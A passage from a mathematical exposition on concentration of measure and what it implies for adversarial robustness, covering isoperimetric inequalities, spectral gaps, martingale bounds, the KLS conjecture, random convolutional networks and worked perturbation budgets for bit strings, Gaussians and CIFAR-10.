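The two-step argument shows that the inputs within b₁ + b₂ of the smaller group have probability at least 1 − γ/2. The larger group has at least half the probability, so the inputs within b₂ of it also have probability at least 1 − γ/2. Inputs with total probability at least 1 − γ are therefore in both sets. An adversary can move each of these inputs to a point with a label from either group, and at least one of those two labels differs from the input's current prediction.

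*Robust in Practice* (2020) applies this version to quantum classifiers. The inputs are N × N unitary matrices, which describe quantum operations, and the constants are k₁ = √2 and k₂ = 1/4. If the prediction-change risk is at most 1 − γ, the budget can be no larger than

$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{N}}\left[\sqrt{\ln\frac{2\sqrt2}{\eta}} + \sqrt{\ln\frac{2\sqrt2}{\gamma}}\right].$$

The formula has two separate roots, as it should, and the 2√2 is k₁ doubled, because the theorem works with η/2 and γ/2.

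The theorem needs some condition on class sizes, because a classifier that gives every input the same label never changes its prediction. It still applies to a perfect classifier, whose predictions match the true labelling c. If two true labels each cover half of a concentrated space, some small change to almost any input will alter its true label. Truth proximity therefore cannot hold at the same budget when the whole input space is concentrated, unless one label covers almost everything.

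### Classifiers with no error

The error-region theorem requires ε > α(b₁), so it never applies when ε is zero. A classifier with no errors has zero risk at every budget, as on the segment. Concentration alone therefore can't rule out a robust classifier, but it does imply that such a classifier must be extremely accurate.

(An error region can have probability zero without being empty, and then the risk may still be high. Suppose a classifier of standard Gaussian inputs is wrong only where the first coordinate is exactly 0. Its error rate is zero, but a budget of 2.58 is enough to reach an error from 99% of the inputs.)

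Robustness requires very high accuracy because the budget b₁ grows only as the square root of ln(k₁/ε). With k₁ = 1, reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises b₁ by a factor of 1.73. Doubling b₁ requires reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a hundred million. Keeping the risk below one half at a fixed budget b requires the error rate to fall exponentially as n increases, to at most k₁exp(−k₂nb²). On the sphere with n = 10,001, a budget of 0.1 requires an error rate of at most about 2 in 10²².

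Liu and Wittek think the exception seldom matters in practice, because a classifier that learns from examples will almost always have a positive error rate. That seems right for large models of natural data, but it doesn't hold in general. Diochnos and colleagues note that computers store numbers with finite precision, so there are only finitely many labelling rules of a given kind, such as half-spaces. A learner can then eventually reach an error rate of exactly zero, though it may need a number of examples exponential in n.

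### Nearby errors that are hard to find

The proof shows that two sets overlap by adding their probabilities, but it doesn't identify a point in the overlap or a direction in which to look for one. The direction can matter a great deal. In the Gaussian half-space example with n = 10,000, an input whose first coordinate is 0 is 2.33 away from the nearest error, but a step of that length in a random direction typically changes the first coordinate by only about 0.02. Even a random step of length 233, more than twice the length of a typical input, would reach an error only about one time in six. Liu and Wittek raise the same issue for quantum states, where a deliberate attack may reach nearby errors that random noise would not. An attacker who can compute the right direction can easily reach an error in the half-space, but finding an efficient attack for a complicated error region is a separate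 problem.

A similar gap exists on the defender's side. The theorem limits the robustness of every classifier with error rate ε, including one whose errors occupy the best possible region. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* notes that even if a slowly expanding region exists, training a classifier whose errors fall there may be much harder, or infeasible. Real classifiers can therefore be far less robust than the bound allows.

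The guarantee is also about random inputs. Inputs with total probability up to γ may be far from every error, and the theorem doesn't identify them. It therefore can't be used to determine whether a classifier is robust on a particular set of inputs with probability less than γ.

### Sets other than the error region

The proof never uses the fact that E consists of errors. Mahloujifar and colleagues remark that any "bad" set with probability above α(b₁) can replace E.

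One such set is the set of inputs to which the classifier gives a particular label. If a classifier gives some label to 1% of inputs, an adversary can perturb almost any input to get that label, with the same budget as for a classifier with a 1% error rate. The appendix states this target-label version. Another such set is the set of inputs on which two classifiers disagree. If they disagree on 1% of inputs, almost every input is close to a point where at least one classifier is wrong.

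Mahloujifar and colleagues also consider a space whose points are training sets of m examples rather than inputs to a classifier. The distance between two training sets is the number of positions where their examples differ, and the bad set consists of the training sets from which a given learning algorithm produces a bad classifier. If this set has a fixed positive probability, an adversary can make a bad classifier almost certain by replacing on the order of √m examples with correctly labeled ones.

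## How a space is proved to be concentrated

The theorem on adversarial risk requires an upper bound on α. Each of the main methods derives one from a single fact about the space, such as its curvature or the independence of its coordinates, because checking every set that covers half of the space is impossible. The choice of method determines the constants k₁ and k₂ in the bound, and sometimes whether the bound decays at a Gaussian rate or only an exponential one.

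### Exact isoperimetry

On the sphere, the sets that expand most slowly are caps, and for standard Gaussian vectors they are half-spaces. These sets have the smallest boundary for their probability, and expanding a set by a tiny distance adds probability in proportion to its boundary. Integrating this over the whole expansion gives, for Gaussian vectors in any dimension,

$$\mu(A_b) \geq \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu(A)) + b\right),$$

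where Φ is the distribution function of a standard normal variable. Half-spaces give equality. For μ(A) = 1/2 the right-hand side is Φ(b), so α(b) = 1 − Φ(b), which is at most ½exp(−b²/2). The inequality also applies directly to small sets, with no separate stage for reaching one half. This is why the half-spaces in the earlier table needed a smaller budget than the sum of the two roots.

For the sphere, Ledoux computes how much of it lies more than b beyond the equator:

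$$\frac{\int_b^{\pi/2} \cos^{n-1}\theta \, d\theta}{\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \cos^{n-1}\theta \, d\theta}.$$

Since cos θ is at most exp(−θ²/2), the numerator is at most a Gaussian tail, which gives the bound exp(−(n−1)b²/2). The Gaussian result is a limit of the spherical one. For a random point on a sphere of radius √N in N dimensions, the distribution of the first n coordinates approaches the standard Gaussian as N grows.

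This method gives the best constants, but it requires knowing the extremal sets, which Ledoux notes are explicitly known in only a few cases. The other methods prove a bound that holds for every set, without identifying the worst one.

### Positive curvature

On a sphere, paths that leave a point in different directions bend towards each other, while in flat space they keep spreading apart. Ricci curvature measures this effect, averaged over directions. A sphere of dimension n and radius R has Ricci curvature (n−1)/R² everywhere.

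Mikhail Gromov, building on ideas of Lévy, proved a comparison theorem for smooth, closed curved spaces. If the Ricci curvature is at least c > 0 at every point and in every direction, then sets expand at least as fast as on a sphere of the same dimension with curvature exactly c. The bound for a sphere of radius R is exp(−(n−1)b²/2R²), so the comparison gives

$$\alpha(b) \leq e^{-cb^2/2}.$$

The only input is the number c. The main application is the rotation group SO(n), the set of n × n rotation matrices. Its usual distance is the Hilbert–Schmidt or Frobenius distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries. A standard calculation gives SO(n) a Ricci curvature of (n−2)/4, and therefore

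$$\alpha(b) \leq e^{-(n-2)b^2/8}.$$

The comparison theorem measures distance along the group. The straight-line distance between two matrices is never longer, so the bound also holds for it. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities on SO(d)*, quotes the same exponent from Elizabeth Meckes's textbook in a bound on the probability that a 1-Lipschitz function exceeds its mean by b.

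This bound has the same form as the one for the unit sphere, with a slightly worse constant, but the distances between rotations are larger. Two random rotations are about √(2n) apart, and the diameter is 2√n when n is even. As a fraction of a typical distance, the necessary expansion is of order 1/n, compared with 1/√n on the sphere. For rotations in 100 dimensions, α is below 1% at b = 0.62, while two random rotations are about 14 apart. The fraction is smaller because a matrix in SO(n) has n² entries and, as on the sphere, the fraction is of order one over the square root of the number of entries.

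### The spectral gap

Curvature bounds are not available for most spaces, and a graph has no curvature in this sense at all. A weaker property is often easier to establish. The spectral gap of a space is the largest number λ such that

$$\lambda \operatorname{Var}(f) \leq \mathbb{E}\,|\nabla f|^2$$

for every sufficiently regular function f. This is the Poincaré inequality, and 1/λ is the Poincaré constant. The inequality means that a function can vary a lot overall only if it is steep on a noticeable part of the space.

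To get concentration from it, take a set A with probability a ≥ 1/2, and let B be the points more than s away from A, with probability β. The function f(x) = min(d(x, A), s) is 0 on A and s on B, so its variance is at least aβs². Its slope is at most 1, and zero on A and on B, so the right-hand side is at most 1 − a − β. The Poincaré inequality then gives

$$\beta \leq \frac{1-a}{1 + \lambda a s^2} \leq \frac{1-a}{1+\lambda s^2/2}.$$

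If s = √(2/λ), the probability left outside A has at least halved. Repeating the argument with the expanded set halves it again, and so on, which leads to

$$\alpha(b) \leq 2^{-b\sqrt{\lambda/2}}.$$

This decay is only exponential. A standard Gaussian has λ = 1, and at b = 5 the spectral bound is about 9%, while the true value of α is about 3 in ten million.

A better proof could improve the rate of the exponential decay that follows from a spectral gap, but it could not make the decay Gaussian. The distribution on the line with density ½exp(−|x|) has a spectral gap, and expanding its left half by a distance b leaves exactly ½exp(−b) of the probability outside. Stronger inequalities, such as logarithmic Sobolev and transport inequalities, give Gaussian decay.

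Noga Alon and Vitali Milman developed the method for graphs in 1985. On a graph, squared differences across edges replace the squared slope, and λ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix. If no vertex has more than D neighbours, the same argument shows that the remaining probability at least halves every √(2D/λ) steps, rounded up. Expanders have bounded D and λ bounded away from zero, which explains their exponential concentration.

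For strings of n bits, D = n and λ = 2, so the bound on the probability halves every √n steps. The √n scale is right, but the bound again falls too slowly. With 10,000 bits, it allows one eighth of the strings to remain outside after 200 steps, while exact isoperimetry allows about 0.003%.

### Revealing one coordinate at a time

For inputs with independent coordinates, a martingale argument gives Gaussian decay without using any geometry. A martingale is a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value always equals the present one. Let f be 1-Lipschitz for the Hamming distance, and suppose the coordinates of x are revealed one by one. The martingale here is the running prediction of f(x), obtained at each step by averaging f over the coordinates still hidden. It starts at the mean of f and ends at f(x).

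Changing one coordinate changes f by at most 1, and because the coordinates are independent, it doesn't affect the distribution of the hidden ones. The possible predictions after each step therefore lie in an interval of length at most 1. By Hoeffding's lemma, a step D with mean zero and values in an interval of length ℓ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{tD} \leq e^{t^2\ell^2/8}.$$

Multiplying the n factors, applying Markov's inequality and choosing t = 4b/n gives McDiarmid's inequality: f exceeds its mean by at least b with probability at most exp(−2b²/n). The same bound holds for the probability that f falls at least b below its mean.

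It remains to pass from functions to sets. Let A have probability p, let f(x) = d(x, A), and let m be the mean of f. On A the function is zero, which is m below its mean, so p ≤ exp(−2m²/n). Points further than b from A exceed the mean by b − m, so for b > m their probability is at most exp(−2(b−m)²/n). Since (b−m)² is never less than b²/2 − m², this gives

$$1 - \mu(A_b) \leq e^{-b^2/n}\, e^{2m^2/n} \leq \frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{p}.$$

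(For b ≤ m the right-hand side is at least 1, so the bound holds trivially.) The result is the inequality of Talagrand that Mahloujifar and colleagues use for products. With p = 1/2, α(b) is at most 2exp(−b²/n). Ledoux's short argument for products, which also uses exponential moments, gives exp(−b²/8n). Its exponent is eight times smaller because he bounds each factor more crudely and loses more in the step from means to sets. *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces* (Talagrand, 1994) goes beyond the Hamming distance and defines closeness to a set in three main ways, each with its own inequalities.

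The coordinates only need to be independent. They can have different distributions and can be objects of any kind, including whole training examples, as in the poisoning result.

Bernard Maurey used martingales for permutations, whose coordinates are not independent. The distance between two permutations is the number of positions where they differ. Suppose the first i − 1 values are known and the next could be u or v. Swapping u and v turns every permutation with u in position i into one with v there, and changes only two positions. Each step of the prediction therefore has a range of at most 2 instead of 1. The rest of the proof is unchanged and gives α(b) ≤ 2exp(−b²/4n).

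### Carrying concentration through a map

Once one space is known to be concentrated, Lipschitz maps extend the result to others. Let φ be a map from X to Y that stretches no distance by more than a factor L, and give Y the distribution of φ(x) for random x in X. Then

$$\alpha_Y(b) \leq \alpha_X(b/L).$$

To prove this, let B be a subset of Y with probability at least one half, and let A be the set of points in X that φ sends into B. Then A has the same probability in X as B has in Y. Since φ sends every point within b/L of A to a point within b of B, the b-expansion of B leaves out at most α_X(b/L) of the probability in Y.

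The uniform distribution on the cube [0,1]ⁿ is a good example. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a standard Gaussian vector produces a uniform point in the cube. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), its value at zero, so L = 1/√(2π) and

$$\alpha_{\text{cube}}(b) \leq \tfrac12 e^{-(b\sqrt{2\pi})^2/2} = \tfrac12 e^{-\pi b^2}.$$

Concentration of the solid ball follows from that of the sphere in the same way. If we choose a random point on the unit sphere in n + 2 dimensions and delete its last two coordinates, the resulting point is uniformly distributed in the n-dimensional unit ball. For n = 1 this is Archimedes' theorem that slices of a sphere with equal thickness have equal surface area. Deleting coordinates never increases a distance, so L = 1. The sphere in n + 2 dimensions has dimension n + 1, so the bound for the ball is exp(−nb²/2).

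The map has to be Lipschitz, and many simple maps are not. Rounding each coordinate of the cube to 0 or 1 produces random bits, but two points on either side of 0.5 can be arbitrarily close and still end up 1 apart. Under Euclidean distance, the corners of the cube are much less concentrated than the solid cube. The Euclidean distance between two bit strings is the square root of the Hamming distance, so the bound becomes exp(−2b⁴/n), and the necessary expansion is of order n^(1/4). It can't be of smaller order, because the number of ones in a random string varies by about √n. For the solid cube, the necessary expansion doesn't grow with n, although typical distances are of order √n in both cases.

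### The constants

The table puts every example in the form α(b) ≤ k₁exp(−k₂nb²). Typical distances are for two independent random points and large n.

| Space | Metric | Measure | k₁ | k₂ | Typical distance | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit sphere of dimension n ≥ 2 | Along the surface | Uniform | 1 | 1/4 | π/2 | Exact isoperimetry |
| Gaussian vectors | Euclidean, divided by √n | Standard normal | 1/2 | 1/2 | √2 | Exact isoperimetry |
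| Bit strings | Fraction of differing bits | Uniform | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | Exact isoperimetry |
| Cube [0,1]ⁿ | Euclidean, divided by √n | Uniform | 1/2 | π | 0.41 | Lipschitz map from the Gaussian |
| Unit ball | Euclidean | Uniform | 1 | 1/2 | √2 | Lipschitz map from the sphere |
| SO(n), n ≥ 3 | Hilbert–Schmidt | Uniform (Haar) | 1 | 1/24 | √(2n) | Ricci curvature |
| Permutations of n objects | Fraction of differing positions | Uniform | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | Martingale |
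| Strings of n independent coordinates | Fraction of differing coordinates | Any product | 2 | 1 | At most 1 | Martingale |

The k₂ entries for the sphere and SO(n) are lower than they need to be for large n, because the definition requires one k₂ for the whole family. On the sphere the exponent is (n−1)/2, so k₂ could approach 1/2 as n grows, and on SO(n) it could approach 1/8. For arbitrary products, the typical distance is the average chance that two independent draws of a coordinate differ. If each coordinate almost always takes the same value, typical distances are much less than 1, and changing a small fraction of the coordinates may not be a small change by comparison.

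The k₂ column alone cannot be used to rank the spaces, because their typical distances differ. The cube has a much larger k₂ than the Gaussian, but its typical distances are 3.5 times shorter.

### When coordinates depend on one another

The theorem for products doesn't apply to photographs or text, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values and each word of a sentence restricts which words can follow. Such dependence can remove concentration completely. If a string consists of n copies of a single random bit, only two strings are possible and they differ in every position, so α stays at 1/2 until b reaches n.

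The martingale proof breaks down at the step where revealing one coordinate should leave the hidden ones unaffected. We can repair it by measuring the effect. Fix the coordinates revealed so far, consider two possible values for the next one, and pair up the possible continuations so that they differ in as few positions as possible on average. Let M be the largest such average, counting the changed coordinate itself. Each step of the prediction then has a range of at most M, and the rest of the proof gives

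$$\alpha(b) \leq 2e^{-b^2/(nM^2)}.$$

Independent coordinates have M = 1 and permutations have M at most 2, so both earlier bounds are special cases. For n copies of one bit, M = n.

A chain of bits shows how quickly the bound weakens as correlation grows. Suppose each bit equals the previous one with probability (1+ρ)/2, so that neighbouring bits have correlation ρ. Two chains that differ at one position can be paired so that they still differ at the next with probability ρ, at the one after with probability ρ², and so on. M is therefore at most 1/(1−ρ). At ρ = 0.9, the bound requires an expansion 10 times as large as for independent bits. At ρ = 0.99, it requires one 100 times as large, which makes the bound useless for 10,000 bits, because even b = n gives only 2/e, or about 0.74. The true effect may be milder. At ρ = 0.9, for example, the standard deviation of the number of ones is only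 about 4.4 times as large as for independent bits.

Katalin Marton, Paul-Marie Samson, and Leonid Kontorovich with Kavita Ramanan proved more refined theorems for weakly dependent sequences. Kontorovich and Ramanan's 2008 paper uses martingales. The constants in these theorems also worsen as the dependence grows, and none of the theorems is much help for an image in which a single fact, such as whether the photograph was taken at night, affects most of the pixels.

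Strong dependence doesn't always destroy concentration, however. A Gaussian vector with covariance matrix Σ is the image of a standard Gaussian vector under a linear map, whose Lipschitz constant is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of Σ. By the Lipschitz-map lemma,

$$\alpha(b) \leq \tfrac12 e^{-b^2/(2\lambda_{\max})},$$

and half-spaces across the direction of largest variance show that the rate is correct. Typical distances are about √(2 tr Σ), where the trace tr Σ is the total variance. As a fraction of a typical distance, the necessary expansion depends on tr Σ/λ_max, which acts as an effective dimension. With n independent coordinates of equal variance, the ratio is n. If one direction carries a fifth of the total variance, it is 5, even for an image with a million pixels. Such a distribution hardly concentrates relative to its overall size.

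### Log-concave distributions

A distribution is log-concave if its density has the form exp(−V) for a convex function V. Gaussians are log-concave, and so is the uniform distribution on any convex body. The coordinates can depend on one another in complicated ways. To fix the scale, mathematicians usually assume that the distribution is isotropic, meaning that its mean is zero and its covariance matrix is the identity.

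In 1995 Ravi Kannan, László Lovász and Miklós Simonovits conjectured that half-spaces are the worst sets for log-concave distributions, up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on the dimension. The conjecture is equivalent to saying that one universal number bounds the Poincaré constant of every isotropic log-concave distribution. *Randomstrasse101* (2026), a collection of open problems, points out that a lower bound on the isoperimetric constant of a log-concave distribution is also equivalent to concentration of Lipschitz functions. The KLS constant ψₙ is the largest inverse isoperimetric constant of any isotropic log-concave distribution in dimension n, and its square is the largest Poincaré constant up to a fixed factor.

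The original proof gave ψₙ of order √n. Yin Tat Lee and Santosh Vempala reduced this to n^(1/4), Yuansi Chen proved a bound that grows more slowly than any positive power of n in 2021, and Bo'az Klartag reached √(log n) in 2023. Klartag's bound was still the record in the December 2025 survey *The Localization Method for High-Dimensional Inequalities*. Letwin's *The KLS constant is $O(\log^{1/4} n)$* improved it in July 2026.

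In October 2026 several groups claimed to have proved the full conjecture, which would bound ψₙ by a constant. Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026), in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture*, give a universal bound without a numerical value. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures*, state that the Poincaré constant is at most 25, and report that Song and Zhang have also obtained a dimension-free bound. These are very recent preprints, so the result should count as provisional until other specialists have checked the proofs. The arguments in the two papers differ, which is somewhat reassuring, although both build on the same recent third-moment estimates. Bizeul and colleagues use a random process that gradually localises the distribution, while Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan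 use a deterministic variational argument. Bizeul and colleagues credit ChatGPT with most of the proofs and ideas, and describe their own work as mainly understanding the proofs and improving the exposition.

If the constant 25 is correct, the spectral-gap argument shows that, for any set containing half the probability, the probability of lying beyond a given distance from it at least halves with every additional √50, or about 7.1, units. This holds in every dimension n, while typical distances between points grow like √(2n). The argument uses only a spectral gap, so it gives exponential decay. Gaussian decay is impossible for the whole class, because vectors with independent exponential coordinates are log-concave and have exponential tails.

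Without the isotropic assumption, the Poincaré constant of a log-concave distribution is at most a universal constant times the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix. The effective dimension tr Σ/λ_max therefore plays the same role as for Gaussians, and dependence not captured by the covariance weakens the bound by at most a constant factor. The obstacle to applying this result to real data is the assumption of log-concavity. The region where a log-concave density exceeds any given level is convex, so the distribution can't consist of separate clusters, one for each class of image.

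### Rotations and random networks

Daniely uses concentration on the rotation group to study the network instead of the data. The input x₀ is fixed, and the weights of an untrained convolutional network are random. Each input has n positions, and each position has a vector of d numbers, called channels. The network computes a real number f(x), whose sign is the predicted label. The adversary succeeds by changing this sign, so the result uses the prediction-change condition.

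The first theorem assumes that d is even and that the first layer is convolutional, with random weights whose distribution doesn't change under rotation. Gaussian weights have this property. The remaining layers can have any width and depth, as long as they are independent of the first and every activation function is odd, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z). Then, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32) over the choice of network, either f(x₀) = 0 or some x with a different sign satisfies

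$$\|x - x_0\| \leq \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{d-2}}\, \|x_0\|_{\mathrm{sp}}.$$

The last factor is the spectral norm of the d × n matrix whose columns are the vectors at the n positions. It never exceeds the ordinary length ‖x₀‖, and for typical random inputs it is smaller by a factor of about √min(d, n).

The proof considers all inputs obtained from x₀ by applying the same rotation U to the vectors at every position. The map from U to the rotated input has Lipschitz constant at most ‖x₀‖_sp, so this set of inputs is concentrated because SO(d) is. Because d is even, reversing the sign of every coordinate is a rotation, and with odd activations it reverses the sign of f. A random rotated input is therefore equally likely to make f positive or negative, and by concentration almost every rotated input is close to inputs of both kinds. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's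 weights the opposite way, which leaves their distribution unchanged. What holds for a random rotated input and a fixed network therefore also holds for the fixed input x₀ and a random network.

The constant 32 comes from converting a bound about means into a bound about sets. Gromov's comparison theorem bounds the expansion of sets directly and would give 8 instead, so the same probability would be reached at half the distance.

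A second theorem covers networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It requires a constant number of convolutional layers with Gaussian weights, vectors of equal length at all positions, and numbers of channels that grow faster than log(nd). Because ReLU is not odd, the two signs might not be equally common, and most of the proof shows that each usually covers at least 1/log d of the rotated inputs. This weaker balance makes the exponent of order τ²/log²d.

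Both theorems depend on d, the number of channels at each position, not on the total size of the input. An ordinary colour image has only three channels. Even with four, any distance that the first theorem guarantees with positive probability is longer than the input. The theorem gives a stronger guarantee if the first layer cuts the image into separate patches of 16 × 16 pixels, since each patch then counts as one position with 768 channels. For τ = 12, the probability is about 98% and the distance is at most 43% of the input's length, ‖x₀‖. The distance is close to that limit when the patches resemble each other, because the spectral norm is then close to ‖x₀‖.

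The proof gives no algorithm for finding x. Daniely contrasts this with earlier work on random fully connected networks, which showed that gradient descent finds adversarial examples, sometimes in a single step. The theorems don't extend to trained networks, because training adapts the first layer to the data, so its weights no longer have a rotation-invariant distribution.

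## How the constants set the size of the perturbation

Depending on the constants, a budget of order √n bits could be too small for anyone to notice or large enough to ruin an image. In every example here, the adversary starts from an error rate of 1% and wants an adversarial risk of 99%, so ε = γ = 0.01.

### Flipping bits

A string of 784 independent fair bits could represent a black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels. Under Hamming distance, the sets that expand most slowly are balls, such as the set of all strings with at most k ones. The number of ones has mean 392 and standard deviation 14, and 1.01% of strings have at most 359. With 65 flips, an adversary can reach this set from any string with at most 424 ones. By symmetry, 1.01% of strings have 425 or more, so 65 flips are enough for 98.99% of strings, and 66 are needed to pass 99%.

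No other error region of that size can make the classifier more robust. Diochnos and colleagues prove a lower bound for an error region of any shape. For a region with a probability of exactly 1%, the bound is 98.98% after 65 flips and 99.2% after 66. They also calculated the number of flips needed for strings of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bits, and found about 2.34√n each time. An average of only about 1.17√n flips per string, or 33 here, is enough to make the classifier wrong on every input.

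More general bounds on α give larger budgets for the same task.

| Argument | Bound | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal sets | Exact | 66 |
| Two steps | Exact α | 66 |
| Two steps | α(b) ≤ exp(−2b²/n) | 85 |
| One step | Talagrand's inequality for products | 85 |
| Two steps | α(b) ≤ 2exp(−b²/n) | 129 |
| Two steps | α(b) ≤ exp(−b²/8n) | 340 |

The two-step argument itself adds no flips here. The extra flips in the lower rows come from the bounds that replace α. With the exact concentration function, each step takes 33 flips. After 33 flips, α is about 0.9%, while exp(−2b²/n) is still 6.2%. The bound 2exp(−b²/n) is 49.9%, which is barely informative because α never exceeds one half. The last bound in the table doesn't fall below one half until 66 flips, which is the total the exact calculation needs for both steps.

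The two rows with 85 flips agree for a simple reason. Talagrand's inequality, which Mahloujifar and colleagues quote for all products, has an exponent of b²/n, half of the correct one for fair bits. On its own this would raise the budget by a factor of √2. But the inequality applies directly to a set of 1%, so both logarithms go under a single root, and for ε = γ this lowers the budget by the same factor:

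$$\sqrt{n \cdot 2\ln 100} = 2\sqrt{\frac{n \ln 100}{2}} \approx 85 \quad\text{for } n = 784.$$

If we weaken Talagrand's inequality to a bound on α and then use the bound twice, we lose that advantage and introduce a factor of 2 in front of the exponential, which gives 129.

All these budgets are of order √n, but 66 flips change one pixel in twelve, which a person could easily see. 340 flips are close to the 392 that separate two random strings on average.

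### A Gaussian in any dimension

For standard Gaussian vectors, the worst error region for the adversary is a half-space, and the exact budget is 4.65 in every dimension, as calculated earlier. A 32 × 32 colour image has n = 3,072 values. In that dimension, a typical input has length 55, so the adversary needs to move it by 8.4% of its length.

The bound α(b) ≤ ½exp(−b²/2) gives a budget of 5.59 instead, because it overestimates α by a factor of 3.3 at b = 2.33, the exact length of each step. The purely exponential bound from the spectral gap gives 18.8, a third of the length of a typical input.

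### When the two steps lose something

The two-step argument gives a tight bound on the Gaussian because the slowest-growing error region with 1% of the probability expands into the slowest-growing region with half the probability, both being half-spaces that face the same way. On a space where the slowest-growing small set expands into a different set with half the probability, the second step underestimates the growth.

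For example, let the inputs form two very tight clusters at distance g, each with half of the probability. Every input is then within about g of every error, so the budget actually needed is about g. But α stays at one half until b reaches g, so both steps in the theorem require g, for a total of 2g.

With the exact α, the two-step argument loses at most a factor of two. Let B be a budget that takes every error region of probability ε to risk 1 − γ. A set of probability 1/2 is larger than such a region, so its B-expansion also covers 1 − γ of the space, and B is enough for the second step. For the first step, suppose the B-expansion of some set of probability 1/2 left out a set of probability ε or more. The B-expansion of the left-out set would cover 1 − γ of the space and so overlap the original set. This is impossible because every left-out point is more than B away from the original set.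 Apart from borderline cases, B is therefore enough for the first step too, and the total is at most 2B.

### What each constant does

Recall that the budget in a normal Lévy family is

$$b = \frac{\sqrt{\ln(k_1/\varepsilon)} + \sqrt{\ln(k_1/\gamma)}}{\sqrt{k_2 n}}.$$

The exact budgets for a standard Gaussian show how little the error rate and the target matter.

| Error rate | To reach 50% risk | To reach 99% | To reach 99.99% |
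|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.61 | 5.00 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 | 6.05 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 6.05 | 7.44 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 | 8.47 |

A classifier that makes 100,000 times fewer mistakes forces the adversary to spend only about twice as much to reach 99%.

The constant k₁ is also inside the logarithms and has even less effect. Replacing ½exp(−b²/2) with 2exp(−b²/2) makes k₁ four times as large but raises the budget only from 5.59 to 6.51, or 16%. At an error rate of one in a million, the same change would have a smaller effect.

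The product k₂n has a much stronger effect because it appears under a square root without a logarithm. Dividing k₂ by four doubles the budget. This is why the bound exp(−b²/8n) was so loose on the 784 bits, even though it has k₁ = 1.

A poor constant also raises the dimension needed for a given guarantee. Suppose we want to guarantee 99% risk when the adversary can change a number of bits equal to 1% of the typical distance between two random strings. The exact calculation gives this guarantee for strings of about 216,000 bits or more, while the two-step theorem with 2exp(−b²/n) requires about 848,000. The theorem's budgets are about twice the exact ones, and budgets relative to typical distances shrink like 1/√n, so halving them takes about four times the dimension.

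### Effective dimension

When coordinates are correlated, the effective dimension tr Σ/λ_max takes the place of n. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, extend the exact Gaussian inequality to any covariance matrix Σ. Under Euclidean distance,

$$\mu(A_b) \geq \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu(A)) + \frac{b}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}}\right),$$

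with equality for half-spaces across the direction of largest variance. The budget for our task is therefore exactly 4.65√λ_max. The root-mean-square distance of an input from the mean is √(tr Σ), so

$$\frac{\text{budget}}{\text{distance from the mean}} = \frac{4.65}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/\lambda_{\max}}}.$$

The budget is smaller than the distance from the mean only if the effective dimension is above 21.6, no matter how many pixels there are.

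For natural images, the eigenvalues decrease roughly as a power of their rank j. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) fits j^(−1.29) to the first 100 eigenvalues of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) quotes exponents of about 1.0 to 1.2 for natural images. The table shows what different spectra would mean for a Gaussian with 3,072 coordinates, assuming each power law holds for all the eigenvalues.

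| Eigenvalues | Effective dimension | Budget as a share of the distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 3,072 | 8.4% |
| Proportional to j^(−0.5) | 109 | 44% |
| Proportional to j^(−1) | 8.6 | 159% |
| Proportional to j^(−1.29) | 3.7 | 242% |

With the CIFAR-10 spectrum, the adversary needs to move inputs by more than twice their typical distance from the mean, which is not a small perturbation.

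Higher resolution wouldn't raise the effective dimension much. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) notes that the effective dimension stays of order 1 when the exponent is above 1, as is typical for natural images. For an exponent of 1.29, it never exceeds 4.05. For an exponent of exactly 1, it grows only as the logarithm of n, reaching about 15 for an image with three million values.

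The fit covers only 100 of the 3,072 eigenvalues, so the value of 3.7 is an extrapolation. A separate measurement limits the effective dimension without relying on the fit. According to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), the first 16 principal components of CIFAR-10 hold about 72% of the total variance, compared with the 68% predicted by the extended power law. The largest of these 16 eigenvalues is at least their average, 4.5% of the total, so the effective dimension is at most about 22. Even at this upper limit, the Gaussian budget is 99% of the distance from the mean.

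The largest covariance eigenvalue, λ_max, limits what a normal Lévy bound can guarantee for any distribution, including non-Gaussian ones such as photographs. Projection onto the leading eigenvector is a 1-Lipschitz function with variance λ_max. If α(b) ≤ k₁exp(−cb²), integrating the bound on deviations from the median shows that any 1-Lipschitz function has variance at most 2k₁/c, so c is at most 2k₁/λ_max. With k₁ = 1, the two-step theorem then needs a budget of at least 3.03√λ_max, which for CIFAR-10 is at least 64% of the distance from the mean. Some error regions could still expand faster than this, but a bound with these constants could not prove it.

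### Guarantees and test budgets

Researchers usually scale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, so an image is a point in the cube [0,1]ⁿ. A common test for CIFAR-10 allows changes of up to 0.5 in Euclidean distance. For comparison, suppose that inputs were uniformly distributed over the cube, which makes the coordinates independent and is very favourable to concentration. With the bound α(b) ≤ exp(−πb²), which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use, the two-step budget for raising 1% to 99% is

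$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{\pi}} \approx 2.4.$$

That is almost five times the test radius. The gap is partly due to a loose bound. The map from a standard Gaussian to the cube shrinks distances by a factor of at least √(2π), so the exact Gaussian budget becomes 4.65/√(2π), or 1.86, on the cube. No argument can bring the cube's budget below about 1.34 for large n, because a half-space across the cube's main diagonal needs that much.

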